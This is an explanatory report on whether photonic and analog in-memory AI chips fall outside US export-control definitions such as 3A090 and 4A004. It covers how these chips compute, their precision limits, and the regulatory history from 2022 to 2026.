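# Could optical and analog AI chips fall outside chip governance mandates?

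## How chip mandates define their targets, and how optical and analog chips compute

AI chips are processors built to multiply large tables of numbers quickly, because training and running a neural network consists mostly of such multiplications. Almost all of them are digital, which means they hold each number as a string of bits and compute with transistors that switch between two states. A few companies and laboratories build photonic processors, which multiply using light, or analog in-memory chips, which multiply using electric currents or charges inside a memory array. Governments that regulate the trade in AI chips mostly define them by performance formulas written for digital hardware, so it is unclear whether the law always treats photonic and analog chips as AI chips, and how much it would matter if it did not.

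Chips attract regulation because a few companies control their supply. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A chip governance mandate is a legal duty attached to the chip itself. The most familiar is the export licence, which the United States has required for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these licences. Another mandate is attestation, which requires a factory exporting an advanced logic chip to presume that the controls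 cover the chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance with a performance statement from an approved designer. Because of smuggling, some US legislators want to add location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where its licence says it is. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

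### The performance formula

All of these duties need a definition of the chips they apply to. In US law it is entry 3A090 of the export control list, which since 2023 has covered integrated circuits with at least one "digital processing unit". The entry ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP). As eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulation, stood in August 2026, the formula was:

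TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates (A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised "TOPS" or "FLOPS" figure. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. Manufacturers must exclude the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros in "sparse" matrices. A data-centre chip enters the strictest tier at a TPP of 4,800, which corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

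Current Nvidia chips are far above this. The TPP figures in the table are calculated from the per-chip and eight-chip specifications Nvidia publishes for its server boards. Nvidia already sells Rubin, its newest chip, in racks of 72.

| Chip and number format | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300, 4-bit floating point | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
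| Rubin, 4-bit floating point | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit floating point | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit floating point | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit integer | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |

Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, about 29 times the threshold. Its headline figure of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second would give a TPP of 200,000, but that figure assumes sparsity, so it does not count.

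The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. At that density, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 has an area of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A designer therefore gains little by splitting a big chip into several small ones.

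Applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. Much optical and analog hardware comes from older, planar processes, so its area doesn't count. When a package joins a large planar photonic die to a small non-planar control chip, the formula divides the optical operations, if they count at all, by the area of the control chip alone, and the density comes out very high. If everything in the package is planar, the applicable area is zero and the density is undefined.

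### Multiplying with light

Most of the optics now going into data centres are interconnects, which move data between chips using light instead of copper wire and do no arithmetic. *Controlling Light*, an essay written around the end of 2023 and published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, called interconnects the most immediate use of silicon photonics, the manufacture of optical parts with standard chip-making methods. Optical computing is more experimental and is aimed at matrix multiplication, which according to the essay makes up over 90 percent of the operations when a large neural network runs.

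A layer of a neural network takes a list of inputs x₁ to x_N and produces a list of outputs, each of which is a weighted sum:

y_j = w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + … + w_jN·x_N

A layer with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights and requires N² multiply-accumulates. In one common photonic design, a laser feeds N parallel waveguides, which are channels in the silicon that guide light much as a fibre does. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each digital input into a voltage that drives a modulator on one of the waveguides. The modulator sets the amplitude of the light in proportion to the input.

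The light then enters a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. In each one, two waveguides meet at a coupler that mixes their light half and half, run side by side, and meet again at a second coupler. Between the couplers, a phase shifter, often a tiny heater, delays the light in one waveguide. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other and waves out of step cancel, so the delay controls how much light leaves by each exit. If light enters by one port and the phases in the two waveguides differ by θ, the interferometer multiplies the input amplitude by factors proportional to sin(θ/2) at one exit and cos(θ/2) at the other, both adjustable through the delay. With a further phase shifter at one port, the interferometer can perform essentially any lossless 2 × 2 transformation, and a grid of N(N−1)/2 of them can perform any lossless N × N one.

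Most weight matrices do not conserve energy in this way. But any matrix can be factored into a lossless transformation, then N separate scalings, then another lossless transformation (the singular value decomposition). Two meshes with a column of adjustable attenuators between them can therefore represent any matrix up to an overall scale factor, using N² interferometers in all. Light crosses the circuit in about a nanosecond or less.

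At each exit, a photodetector turns the light into a current. On its own, a detector responds to power, the square of the amplitude, and so loses the sign of the result. Designers therefore mix the output with a reference beam, which makes the current follow the amplitude, including its sign. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then converts the current to a number. Other designs give each input its own wavelength, use tunable filters to dim each wavelength according to its weight, and use a single detector to add the results.

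A mesh with 128 inputs and 128 outputs that accepts ten billion new input lists per second would perform 128² × 10¹⁰, or about 164 trillion, multiply-accumulates per second. At 8 bits, the US formula would give it a TPP of about 2,600, a little over half the threshold and less than 2 percent of a Rubin's. To compete on throughput, a product would need dozens of such meshes in a package, or larger or faster ones.

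Changing the weights is much slower than using them. A heater takes about ten microseconds to settle, in which time this mesh could process 100,000 input lists. A model with a trillion weights would have to be loaded into the mesh in about 61 million parts. The hardware therefore needs either much faster phase shifters or very large batches of inputs for each setting.

### Multiplying in a memory array

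An analog in-memory chip gets the same weighted sum from Ohm's law and from the fact that currents meeting in a wire add up. Memory cells sit where rows and columns of wire cross. The conductance of each cell, meaning how easily it passes current, stores one weight. DACs put the inputs on the rows as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the column wire collects the sum:

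I_j = G_1j·V₁ + G_2j·V₂ + … + G_Nj·V_N

With 0.1 volts on one row, 0.2 volts on the next, and conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens in a column, the column carries 1 + 4 = 5 microamperes. An ADC at the bottom of the column measures the total. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other. Some chips use capacitors and add charges instead, partly because it is easier to manufacture capacitors to a consistent size than to set resistive cells to an exact value.

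This design is attractive because the weights stay in place, whereas a GPU has to fetch them from memory, but its capacity is limited. A trillion weights, each stored in a pair of cells, would occupy more than seven million arrays of 512 by 512 cells. If a chip can't hold all of a model's weights, it has to rewrite its cells as it runs, and many of the memory types used are slow to write and wear out.

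### What stays electronic

In both kinds of machine, the analog part performs one step, and digital electronics handle the steps before and after it. An array of N inputs and N outputs needs N DACs and N ADCs to do N² multiplications, so it needs fewer converters per multiplication as it grows. Much of the argument that analog computing saves energy depends on that ratio. But larger optical meshes lose more light and longer wires lose more voltage, which limits how large designers can make the arrays. The 128-input mesh above already needs 256 converters, each handling ten billion samples per second.

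Large matrices do not fit in one array. Computing each output of a layer with 16,384 inputs takes 128 such meshes, or 128 passes through one mesh, and a digital circuit usually adds the partial results. Digital circuits also tend to handle the non-linear steps between layers, such as setting negative values to zero or rescaling a list so that it sums to one. These steps are hard to do optically because light beams in ordinary materials pass through each other without interacting. Attention, the operation in which a language model compares each word with the others, is also awkward because it multiplies two sets of freshly computed numbers, so there is no fixed matrix to load in advance. Controllers have to recalibrate the analog parts continually because heat shifts the phase of light and stored conductances drift.

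If the optics made 90 percent of the work instantaneous and left the other 10 percent unchanged, the task would run at most ten times faster. But operation counts are only a rough guide to time, and the remaining steps often take a larger share of the time than of the operations because they wait for memory.

Faster arithmetic does not remove the limit that memory sets on a chip's speed. According to NVIDIA's server specifications, each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, reads up to 22 terabytes per second from it, and peaks at 8,750 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second. To keep the processor busy, each 8-bit weight it reads must be used in about 400 multiplications. When a model writes text for a few users at a time, each weight is used far fewer times, and the GPU's arithmetic units sit partly idle. A photonic processor fed from the same memory would also sit partly idle. In-memory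 chips avoid this problem only while the model fits in their arrays.

### Noise and usable bits

A digital multiplier gives the same answer every time, while an analog multiplier's answer includes some noise. The useful measure of analog precision is effective bits, the number of bits of an ideal converter with the same total error.

The conversion is simple. An ideal converter with b bits divides its range into 2^b steps and makes an error of up to half a step. One more bit halves the step, which halves the error and cuts the error power to a quarter. A factor of four is about 6 decibels. For a signal that fills the range, the rule is:

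signal-to-noise ratio in decibels ≈ 6.02 × effective bits + 1.76

Four effective bits require about 26 decibels and eight require about 50, meaning a signal with around 100,000 times the power of the noise.

In optics, the random arrival of photons sets a minimum noise level. If a detector receives n photons per interval on average, a single count will typically be off by about √n, a relative error of 1/√n. Halving that error takes four times as many photons, so once photon noise dominates, each extra bit of precision requires roughly four times the optical power. Reducing the error from one part in 16 to one part in 256 raises the number of photons needed per reading from 256 to about 65,000.

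At the infrared wavelength common in telecoms, 65,000 photons carry about 8 femtojoules. A detector that takes ten billion readings per second needs about 84 microwatts of light, and the 128 detectors of the example mesh need 11 milliwatts in total. If 99 percent of the light is lost on the way, the laser has to supply about 1 watt, which is feasible. Four more bits of precision would multiply that by 256, to about 275 watts of light, before counting the losses in the laser. Real machines also have errors that more light cannot remove, including those from imperfect couplers, leakage between neighbouring channels and mis-set weights. In-memory arrays have similar errors from cell variation and thermal noise, and the energy use of their ADCs also rises about fourfold per bit at high precision.

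Digital AI chips have moved towards the low precision that suits analog hardware. Epoch AI notes that common AI number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. But an analog machine with 8-bit inputs is not equivalent to a GPU in 8-bit mode. The GPU multiplies short numbers but adds up the products at higher precision, and its floating-point formats adapt to large and small values. An exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can take 23 bits, while a typical analog chip reads that sum through a single converter of perhaps 8 bits. Positive and negative terms also cancel, so a typical sum of 128 random terms is only about an eleventh of the maximum, which leaves about 3.5 of the converter's bits unused. The designer can recover those bits by narrowing the converter's range, but the largest values will then be clipped.

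A chip can recover precision by splitting each 8-bit number into two 4-bit halves and combining the results digitally. It then needs four multiplications instead of one, which cuts its throughput to a quarter.

None of this enters the TPP formula, which uses the bit length of the inputs. The nearest equivalent in an analog chip would be the resolution of its DACs, so a machine with 8-bit inputs and five effective bits at the output would score as an 8-bit machine. The eCFR entry for ADC equipment, on the same list, states that effective bits do not determine a converter's resolution, but entry 3A090 has no such note.

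### The scale of the frontier, and four tests

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion of these operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of nearly 16,000. By this measure, a Rubin equals almost nine H100s.

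Grok 4, a 2025 model, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the leading models of 2026 have probably used more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for one of them, which seems plausible but is an outsider's estimate.

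The sites are easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Memphis data centre of that name at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and $35.8 billion. At 40 percent of its peak 8-bit rate, the site would finish a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in about 17 days. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site by power capacity in November 2026 was the Amazon site at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Individual developers use more computing capacity than a single site can hold. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

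Four tests help identify frontier-relevant compute, meaning hardware that could handle a significant share of the training or large-scale use of the most capable models.

- Throughput per package. The reference points are a TPP of 4,800 and Rubin's 140,000. What counts is the speed on dense matrices with converters and memory included, since the optical core alone can look very fast.
- Precision, in effective bits at the output of the sum. The practical question is whether a large model running on the chip keeps the accuracy it has on a GPU at 8 or 4 bits.
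- Ability to train. Training sends errors backwards through the transposed matrices and then adjusts the weights, often by tiny amounts, at every step. This demands frequent writing and fine precision, which are both weak points of analog hardware.
- Volume of supply. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A much lower bar is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) rates at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Matching even that would take about 267,000 packages with a TPP of 4,800 each.

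A chip that cannot train models could still matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users, so an inference-only machine that did well on the other three tests could take over much of the work and free GPUs for training. Low volume is harder to make up for, because a chip with a tenth of a Rubin's throughput needs ten times as many packages to do the same work, plus the memory and links to connect them.

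## The US AI chip rule: analog chips named in 2022, digital units only since 2023

The United States first put AI chips on its export control list in October 2022, under an entry, 3A090, that explicitly covered analog chips. A year later BIS rewrote the entry and removed the analog wording. Since then it has applied to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units", so whether a photonic or in-memory accelerator needs an export licence depends on what that phrase means.

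### The 2022 text

The entry that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued had one condition about links and another about speed. A chip came under it only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and ignoring traffic with volatile memory such as HBM. It also had to score 4,800 or more under one of four paragraphs:

- Paragraph a.1 dealt with digital processors that execute instructions. It multiplied their trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length of the operation.
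- Paragraph a.2 scored other digital "primitive computational units", such as fixed arrays of multipliers, in the same way.
- Paragraph a.3 dealt with "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units and multiplied their TOPS by 8.
- Paragraph a.4 added up the scores of chips that mixed these kinds of circuit.

BIS defined a primitive computational unit broadly, as anything that takes one or more inputs, holds zero or more adjustable weights and produces one or more outputs. The inputs, weights and outputs could be digital numbers or analog signal levels. Its examples included analog multipliers and units using photonics, non-linear optics, analog memory or memristors (resistive memory cells that can hold a range of values). The interferometer mesh and the memory array described above both fit that list.

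An analog voltage has no bit length, so BIS in effect treated every analog unit as 8-bit. An analog chip reached the threshold at 600 TOPS whatever its real precision, while a digital chip working in 4-bit numbers reached it at 1,200. The rule was therefore fairly strict for analog machines with five or six effective bits.

The condition about links was easier to avoid, at least for some designs. An in-memory chip that holds a whole small model only has to receive inputs and send out answers, so it could stay well below 600 gigabytes per second however fast it multiplied. A photonic chip that gets its inputs from a separate control chip needs far more traffic. At one byte per number, the 128-input mesh from the earlier example takes in 1.28 terabytes per second and sends out the same amount.

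The rule for counting operations was hard to apply. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. In ordinary usage, a weighted sum of 128 inputs takes 128 multiplications and 127 additions, which makes 255 operations. If the 128 weights count as inputs too, N is 256 and the same sum takes 511. For the example mesh, the choice decides the outcome:

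ordinary count: 128 outputs × 255 × 10¹⁰ per second ≈ 326 TOPS, and 326 × 8 ≈ 2,600

literal count: 128 outputs × 511 × 10¹⁰ per second ≈ 654 TOPS, and 654 × 8 ≈ 5,200

Another note set the TOPS figure at the highest value the manufacturer claimed, and manufacturers generally use a count close to the ordinary one. So the same mesh could be far below the threshold or well above it, depending on which note an exporter followed.

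Chips that did not meet the criteria for 3A090 were usually covered by a less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, which applied to any otherwise unlisted integrated circuit with at least 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth. BIS kept this entry in 2023 and never limited it to digital chips, so it would normally still cover an analog accelerator that 3A090 no longer does. The restrictions are much lighter, though, because BIS applied only anti-terrorism controls to 3A991.p. In 2022, those controls required a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea but not, on that ground, for China.

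### The 2023 rewrite

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, which it summarised and answered in the preamble to its October 2023 revision (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Several were about how to calculate TOPS. One commenter pointed out that neither the rule nor the industry had a consistent definition of "operations". Another asked for a formula. A third worried that "bit-manipulation operations", which the notes counted, might include any kind of data processing. BIS agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide, but after consulting its technical advisory committee it decided to revise the text to simplify the calculation. The resulting TPP formula counts only multiply-accumulates, which avoids having to define an operation.

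BIS also had a security reason for the rewrite, having learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. It therefore removed paragraphs a.1 to a.4, added the performance density test, and created a second tier, 3A090.b, for less powerful data-centre chips. This tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

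Both tiers begin with the same condition about digital processing units. Deleting paragraph a.3 also removed the convention of multiplying by 8, the definition of a primitive computational unit, and the list that named photonics and memristors.

BIS gave no reason for dropping analog chips. Section C.1 of the preamble describes the changes to 3A090, including the new parameters, the exemption for chips not meant for data centres, the clearer technical notes and the longer list of countries, but it does not mention analog circuits. Neither do BIS's replies to comments about how to calculate a chip's score.

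BIS may have dropped the clause on purpose, perhaps because the definition of a primitive computational unit was the most confusing part of the entry. The drafters may also have condensed four paragraphs into one, starting from the opening words of a.1 ("One or more digital processor units"), and left out a.3 by accident. The preamble fits an accident somewhat better, because BIS wrote there that the new paragraphs expanded the scope of control compared with 2022 and gave no hint that they removed any category of chip.

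The preamble differs from the regulatory text in at least one other place. In reply to a comment about the link condition, BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition in the revised 3A090, but that entry doesn't contain it. 3A991.p still does.

None of this gives an exporter much to rely on. Lawyers usually start by presuming that an agency that deletes a clause means to change the rule.

### The wording in force

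The 2026 text on eCFR still has the 2023 condition at the start of both tiers. BIS has added a paragraph on high-bandwidth memory and a presumption for chip factories, but the wording of its technical notes on TPP has hardly changed since 2023. The notes do not define a digital processing unit, and the term lacks the quotation marks that BIS puts around terms it has defined, such as 'total processing performance'.

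The 2026 amendments mostly concern who needs a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. That rule amends parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations, but not part 774, which contains the definition of an AI chip.

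The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, amends part 774. BIS's summary lists four changes: a licence requirement for chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely, licence requirements for five more countries, tighter presumptions for chip factories and packagers, and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), opens with the same four changes. Neither list includes a change to the digital-unit condition.

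### A digital-only reading and a whole-chip reading

On a digital-only reading of 3A090, a chip with no digital circuits is outside the entry, and only the digital circuits on a mixed digital and analog chip count towards the threshold. On a whole-chip reading, a single digital unit brings the chip under the entry, and every processing unit on it, including the analog ones, counts towards TPP.

The history favours the digital-only reading, because BIS had a clause for analog units and another for mixed chips, and it removed both. The TPP formula also supports this reading, since it requires a bit length and BIS removed the only provision that assigned a notional bit length to analog units. The entry covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", and the second "having" most naturally attaches to the nearest noun, which is the units. Cleary Trade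 Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a law firm's commentary, paraphrases this as "digital processing units that have either", which suggests the same reading, though the paraphrase was meant as a summary and was not written with analog chips in mind.

The definition of TPP is the best evidence for the whole-chip reading. BIS aggregates TPP "over all processing units on the integrated circuit" and does not use the word "digital" there. Performance density, the other half of the threshold, divides TPP by die area, which would make little sense for a single unit on the chip. This suggests that the second "having" refers to the chip. The missing bit length is also a fairly small problem, because most analog accelerators receive their inputs as digital numbers, and if a company advertises an 8-bit machine, the formula can use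 that figure.

The entry's list of examples names "in-memory processors" alongside GPUs and other accelerators, but this is weaker evidence that analog chips are covered than it first seems. The same words were already in the 2022 list, when the entry had a separate clause for analog units, so BIS did not add them to fill the gap. Some in-memory processors are digital, with ordinary logic gates built into or beside the memory. A listed item also still has to meet the entry's conditions, which is why a slow GPU needs no licence under 3A090.

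Each reading fits part of the text poorly. If any digital circuit is enough, the word "digital" excludes almost nothing, since nearly every modern chip contains some digital logic. If only digital units count, "all processing units" has to mean "all digital processing units", which BIS could easily have written. The whole-chip reading seems stronger for mixed chips, because the definition of TPP is explicit and the contrary evidence is mostly inference from an unexplained deletion. A chip with no digital processing unit is outside the entry on either reading, unless the list of examples can override the entry's opening words, which is doubtful.

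The number of chips in that position depends on what counts as a digital processing unit. A converter changes the form of a number without computing anything, so a chip with only converters and analog arrays probably has no such unit. A circuit that adds up partial sums, or a small processor that schedules the work, probably counts as one. As described earlier, most practical designs need such circuits.

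A designer who wanted to stay outside 3A090 could put the analog engine on one chip and all the digital work on another. Placing both chips in one package might not help, because BIS, in its note on memory, classifies "co-packaged integrated circuits" by their dominant function, which suggests that it sees a package as a single item. Separate packages on a circuit board would be a stronger case, but the example mesh would then have to move about 2.6 terabytes per second across the board, which would use up part of the energy that analog computing is supposed to save.

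Exporters may ask BIS for an official classification of a particular product. A ruling on one hybrid chip would settle the matter for that chip, but it would not bind a competitor with a different layout.

### One chip under each text

A hypothetical in-memory accelerator performs 700 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs, by the ordinary count. Its maker sells it for data centres. One version contains only analog arrays and converters. A hybrid version adds a digital unit that sums partial results and handles the steps between layers. This unit can perform 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

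| Text and reading | Analog-only version | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, links of 600 GB/s or more | 700 × 8 = 5,600, controlled | 5,600 + 160 = 5,760, controlled |
| October 2022, slower links | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Current text, digital-only reading | No digital unit, not controlled | TPP of 160, not controlled |
| Current text, whole-chip reading | No digital unit, not controlled unless the list of examples is enough | TPP of 5,760, controlled |

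On the whole-chip reading, the current text is stricter for the hybrid than the 2022 text was, because slow links no longer exempt it. On the digital-only reading, the same chip would need 30 times as much digital computing power to reach the 4,800 threshold.

The result also depends on precision. If the arrays took 4-bit inputs, they would still have scored 5,600 under the 2022 text. Under today's formula they would score 2,800, and the hybrid would have a TPP of 2,960 if everything on it counts. That is below the main threshold, so the hybrid's tier would depend on its density, and therefore on how it was manufactured. With a non-planar digital die of 200 square millimetres, the density would be 14.8, which would put the hybrid in the strictest tier. If the whole chip came from an older planar process, its density would be undefined and neither tier would clearly apply.

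3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Analog chips for cars, cameras or laptops can therefore stay outside the entry whichever reading is right.

### Chips made abroad with US technology

The definition also determines how far US law applies beyond US borders. US export rules ordinarily apply to goods that are in the United States or come from it. Under a foreign direct product rule, they also apply to goods made elsewhere with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security created such a rule for AI chips, § 734.9(h) of the regulations.

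Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an accelerator for a customer in China. BIS would first check whether the chip was produced with US technology. This test is usually easy to meet because commercial foundries depend heavily on US design software and equipment. BIS would then check whether the chip falls under 3A090, or the product under 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards containing such chips, or under one of several related entries for items of the same performance. Finally, it would check the destination.

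In 2022 the rule applied to goods bound for China. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to other countries on its national security, missile technology and arms embargo lists, except for certain partner countries. BIS also extended it to goods for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated. The rule now applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

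§ 734.9(h) does not apply to the Taiwanese accelerator if the chip is not in 3A090 or a related entry, whatever equipment the foundry used and wherever the chip is going. The digital-unit condition therefore has larger consequences for foreign-made chips than for American ones. An analog accelerator shipped from California is subject to US export regulations even if it is outside 3A090, and BIS can restrict it based on its buyer or use. The same accelerator shipped from Taiwan may be outside US jurisdiction unless another rule covers it or it contains enough controlled US parts.

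The same definition applies to design files. Since 2022 a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to send the design of a 3A090 chip from China to a foundry abroad, if it made the design with certain US-controlled software. BIS explained that Chinese firms had designed chips that were later diverted to military modernisation. The requirement does not apply to designs outside 3A090.

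BIS's 2023 guidance for foundries also suits digital chips best. It treats an order as a warning sign if the customer is located or headquartered in a country of concern, such as China, and the product will contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The foundry should then presume that the chip probably needs a licence unless it learns otherwise. A photonic processor needs relatively few transistors for its optics, and an in-memory chip that keeps all its weights in its own arrays may not need high-bandwidth memory. An order for either might not meet the warning criteria, even if the chip were fast enough to need a licence on the whole-chip reading.

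Some other rules close part of the gap because they apply to particular customers. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a separate foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. If one of them is a party to the sale, a foreign-made chip can need a licence even if 3A090 does not cover it, so an analog design gives the buyer no advantage.

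A rule for parts destined for supercomputers in China can also apply to chips outside 3A090. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Analog arrays with fewer than ten effective bits do neither kind of arithmetic, so a system built mainly from them would qualify only if its digital chips reached either speed on their own.

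The data-centre control of November 2026 also relies on 3A090. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for chips in 3A090 and related entries when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It takes 86 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, a little more than one rack, to reach that threshold, or 2,084 of the hypothetical hybrid chips if all their units count. If only digital units count, the hybrids are outside 3A090, and a data centre could install any number of them without a licence under this control.

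## Other definitions: "optical computers" on export lists, and limits counted in operations

A photonic machine outside 3A090 may still need an export licence, because 4A004, a much older entry on the same list, covers "optical computers". The entry also covers "neural computers" and has no performance threshold, so it applies to a laboratory prototype with four waveguides as well as to a data-centre machine. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on a list of goods with both civilian and military uses and control them under their own laws. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all use nearly the same wording, and so does Hong Kong, which is not a member. Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* marks amended lines with legal notice numbers going back to 1999. 4A004 has none, so its wording is probably at least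 that old.

### Whether a photonic processor is an "optical computer"

In the US text on eCFR, an optical computer must be "designed or modified to use light to represent data", and its "computational logic elements" must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". A photonic processor meets the first condition while the data is in the mesh. The second is harder to meet, because it best fits a machine that many researchers hoped to build in the 1980s and 1990s, in which one light beam would switch another as a transistor switches a current, and the data would stay in optical form throughout. Today's photonic processors convert the data back to electronic form after each layer of the network.

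Within a layer, though, the optical devices, which do most of the arithmetic, are directly coupled. In the usual rectangular layout, a signal in the 128-input design crosses up to 128 interferometers in the first mesh, an attenuator, and up to 128 more interferometers in the second mesh before it reaches a detector.

But an interferometer only mixes two beams in set proportions, which engineers would not normally call logic. The steps that look more like logic, such as setting negative values to zero, happen in digital circuits, and detectors and converters connect each layer to the next. The more natural reading seems to be that the definition refers to the machine as a whole, in which case a hybrid is probably outside it. The mesh is still close enough that a careful exporter would ask BIS for a classification. The case for calling a design an optical computer is weaker if light passes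 through only a modulator and a filter before detection. A machine that kept the signal in light through several layers, including the non-linear steps, would clearly qualify.

The third item in 4A004, "systolic array computers", shows that the names can mislead. Google's TPUs are built around systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass data from neighbour to neighbour. But the definition requires that the user can control the flow of data "at the logic gate level", which TPU customers cannot do. BIS lists TPUs as an example under 3A090 instead.

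### What the entry requires of exporters

The classification matters most for sales to China. An analog accelerator outside 3A090 would usually fall under 3A991.p, which on its own requires no licence for China. 4A004 carries a national security control (NS Column 2 in the US country chart) that requires a licence for China and for most countries outside the main US alliances. It also carries the same anti-terrorism control as 3A991.p. Exporters may send 4A004 goods worth up to $5,000 to some destinations without a licence, but not to China. The entry covers "specially designed" assemblies and components as well as complete computers, so a photonic chip made for an optical computer could need a licence when sold separately.

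An older foreign direct product rule applies to goods under national security controls, so an optical computer made abroad and bound for China can need a US licence too. This is true only if the US technology or plant used to make it is also under such controls.

If a computer described in 4A004 also meets the performance limits for AI chips, it falls under paragraph 4A004.z, and in the strictest tier it needs a licence for every destination. The limits come from 4A090, the entry for computers that contain controlled AI chips. A technical note there counts analog and hybrid computers as computers. This slightly supports the whole-chip reading of 3A090, since BIS evidently expected some analog machines to qualify. It does not settle the question, because the entry still requires a chip that reaches the 3A090 limits, and an ordinary GPU inside an analog computer could be that chip.

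Exports of listed items from the EU always require a licence, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a seller of trade-compliance software. A standing general authorisation covers most listed goods going to close partners such as the United States and Japan, so the requirement mainly affects exports to other countries, including China.

### In-memory chips as "neural computers"

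The definition of a neural computer describes an in-memory chip better than its age would suggest. It covers devices that mimic neurons and are distinguished by hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many computing components "based on previous data". In a memory array, each cell's conductance is a weight that the hardware can change. The number of wires is fixed, but setting a cell's conductance close to zero effectively removes a connection.

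The phrase "based on previous data" is hard to apply to most in-memory chips sold for inference, because a GPU has already worked out the weights they receive. Those weights do depend on earlier data, but the chip only stores them. A chip that adjusts its own conductances as it learns fits much better, as does a research chip such as Intel's Loihi, which can change its connection strengths while it runs. A photonic mesh with a circuit that retunes its phase shifters from training errors could also qualify.

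If loading trained weights were enough to meet the definition, it might cover every GPU and the neural accelerators in phones, regardless of performance. Because that reading is so broad, inference-only chips are probably outside the entry, and chips that train themselves are probably inside it. This is odd for regulators concerned with computing power, since a tiny learning chip would need a licence while a very fast inference machine would not.

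### Neural network chips, optical circuits and fast converters

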